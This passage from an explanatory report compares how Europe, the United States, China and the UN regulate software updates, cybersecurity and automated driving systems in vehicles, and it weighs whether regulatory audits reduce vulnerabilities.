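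If the company concludes that the update does not affect the approval, it documents its reasons and releases the software without asking anyone. The company therefore makes the most important decision itself, which is risky. Jeep's telematics update, for example, might have looked irrelevant to the approved parts of the car. Regulation 156 requires a process for finding dependencies between systems, but a company cannot list a dependency it does not know about.

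In the United States, the company can release the new prediction method as soon as it is satisfied with its own tests. Federal standards do not test how well a car predicts the movements of a bus. The government learns of a fault from complaints, mandatory crash reports, the company or the press. Waymo issued its recall 16 weeks after the release.

European approval would have caught the fault only if someone had tested the car at a stopped school bus, but it would have given a second group of engineers the chance to think of that test. It could also have delayed the repair. An approval system should have a fast route for small safety repairs, with a fuller examination afterwards.

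### China's standards and its control of driving updates

China has two mandatory standards that resemble the UN regulations, GB 44495-2024 for cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026, and apply to older types from January 2028. They require management systems for security and updates. The cybersecurity standard also specifies technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle's outside connections, communications, updates and data, whereas an authority using Regulation 155 has more freedom to decide what to test.

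The controls on updates to driving functions are stricter. In 2021 China's industry ministry prohibited manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions online without its approval. In the robotaxi example, the new prediction method would therefore need approval in China even if the company thought the change was minor. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules on updates generally. Manufacturers have to file details of their updates with the authorities, and an update that repairs a safety defect has to follow the recall rules.

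A further mandatory standard will cover automated driving. By June 2026 the industry ministry had finished drafting it and was seeking final approval, according to Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The draft sets separate requirements for systems that may hand control back to a driver and for those that need no driver within their set conditions. It also adds uniform test scenarios, which make different cars easier to compare, but companies may tune their software to pass them.

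### The American ban on Chinese and Russian software

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting software for a car's outside communications and for its ADS when the developer is under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule took effect on March 17, 2025, but its bans apply from later dates.

| What the rule prohibits | Starting date |
|---|---|
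| Cars containing the restricted software | Model year 2027 |
| New connected cars from manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
| Importing restricted communications hardware | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year |

Under this timetable, the software ban already applies to the 2027 models that reached dealers during 2026. Manufacturers must submit declarations of compliance and keep records to support them. The department can authorise exceptions. The rule applies only to passenger vehicles below 10,001 pounds, so it would not cover a city bus like the Yutong Ruter tested.

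Open-source software is exempt, and so is code from before March 17, 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. Manufacturers therefore do not have to replace everything at once, but if an old Chinese-written component turns out to have a security weakness, the people who know it best may not be allowed to fix it.

The rule addresses the risk that a government could order a supplier to misuse its legitimate access. Technical tests handle this risk badly, and a signature check would not detect such misuse. But country of origin is not a measure of quality. The weaknesses that researchers found at Kia and Subaru had nothing to do with Chinese or Russian software.

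### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules for vehicles with ADS. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, explains how they differ. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries to write into their own laws, and works with either type approval or self-certification. It can therefore suit the United States, which supported it, but it does not bind American manufacturers until the government makes it a domestic rule.

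UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is right for Regulation 185. A United Nations (2026) notification of July 30 gives countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January unless more than a fifth of them do, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

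Under the new rules, an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. AUTOCRYPT says the rules also treat cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, in line with Regulations 155 and 156.

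Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. The rules set no single score that every vehicle must reach. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, since a fixed test could soon be out of date. But judging a safety case is difficult, and two authorities could disagree about whether the same one is good enough.

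The forum is already planning changes, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and more uniform audits of safety management, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. A recovery plan would be useful whether an attack or a bad update stopped the fleet.

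### Do audits reduce vulnerabilities?

No published study appears to measure whether Regulation 155 has reduced the number of weaknesses in vehicles or the harm from attacks. Such a study would be difficult because manufacturers often sell similar software in countries with and without the regulation, which leaves no clean comparison group. The number of known weaknesses also depends on how hard people look for them. If audits made companies search more thoroughly, the count could rise while the cars became safer.

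Critics can argue that audits reward good paperwork more than good engineering, because the manufacturer writes the risk assessment, chooses the protections and carries out most of the tests, while the authority sees only a sample. The Bluetooth flaws used in the PerfektBlue attack give this criticism some support. They affected brands that sell in Europe, and the supplier's fix was slow to reach the cars even though Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage supplier risks and respond in reasonable time. The case is not conclusive, because some of those cars may have been built before the regulation applied to them.

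One argument for requiring these documents is that companies have to do work that many would otherwise neglect. A manufacturer cannot describe how it detects attacks on cars already sold unless it has a way to detect them. It also has to name the people responsible for the work, keep data that investigators can use after an attack and report to the authority every year. The authority can withdraw approval, which is a serious threat to a company still selling the model. Under American recall law, a company can be punished for an unsafe result, but it does not have to do the same monitoring beforehand.

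Audits are best suited to these basic duties. An auditor can check fairly reliably whether a company has someone to receive reports of security flaws, or knows which cars contain a faulty Bluetooth component. It is much harder to judge from documents whether an attacker could get from the infotainment unit to the brakes. Authorities could make their audits more convincing by having independent testers attack vehicles without telling the manufacturer in advance which parts they will try. Authorities could also publish how long each manufacturer takes to repair known weaknesses, since the annual reports now go to the authority and not to the public.
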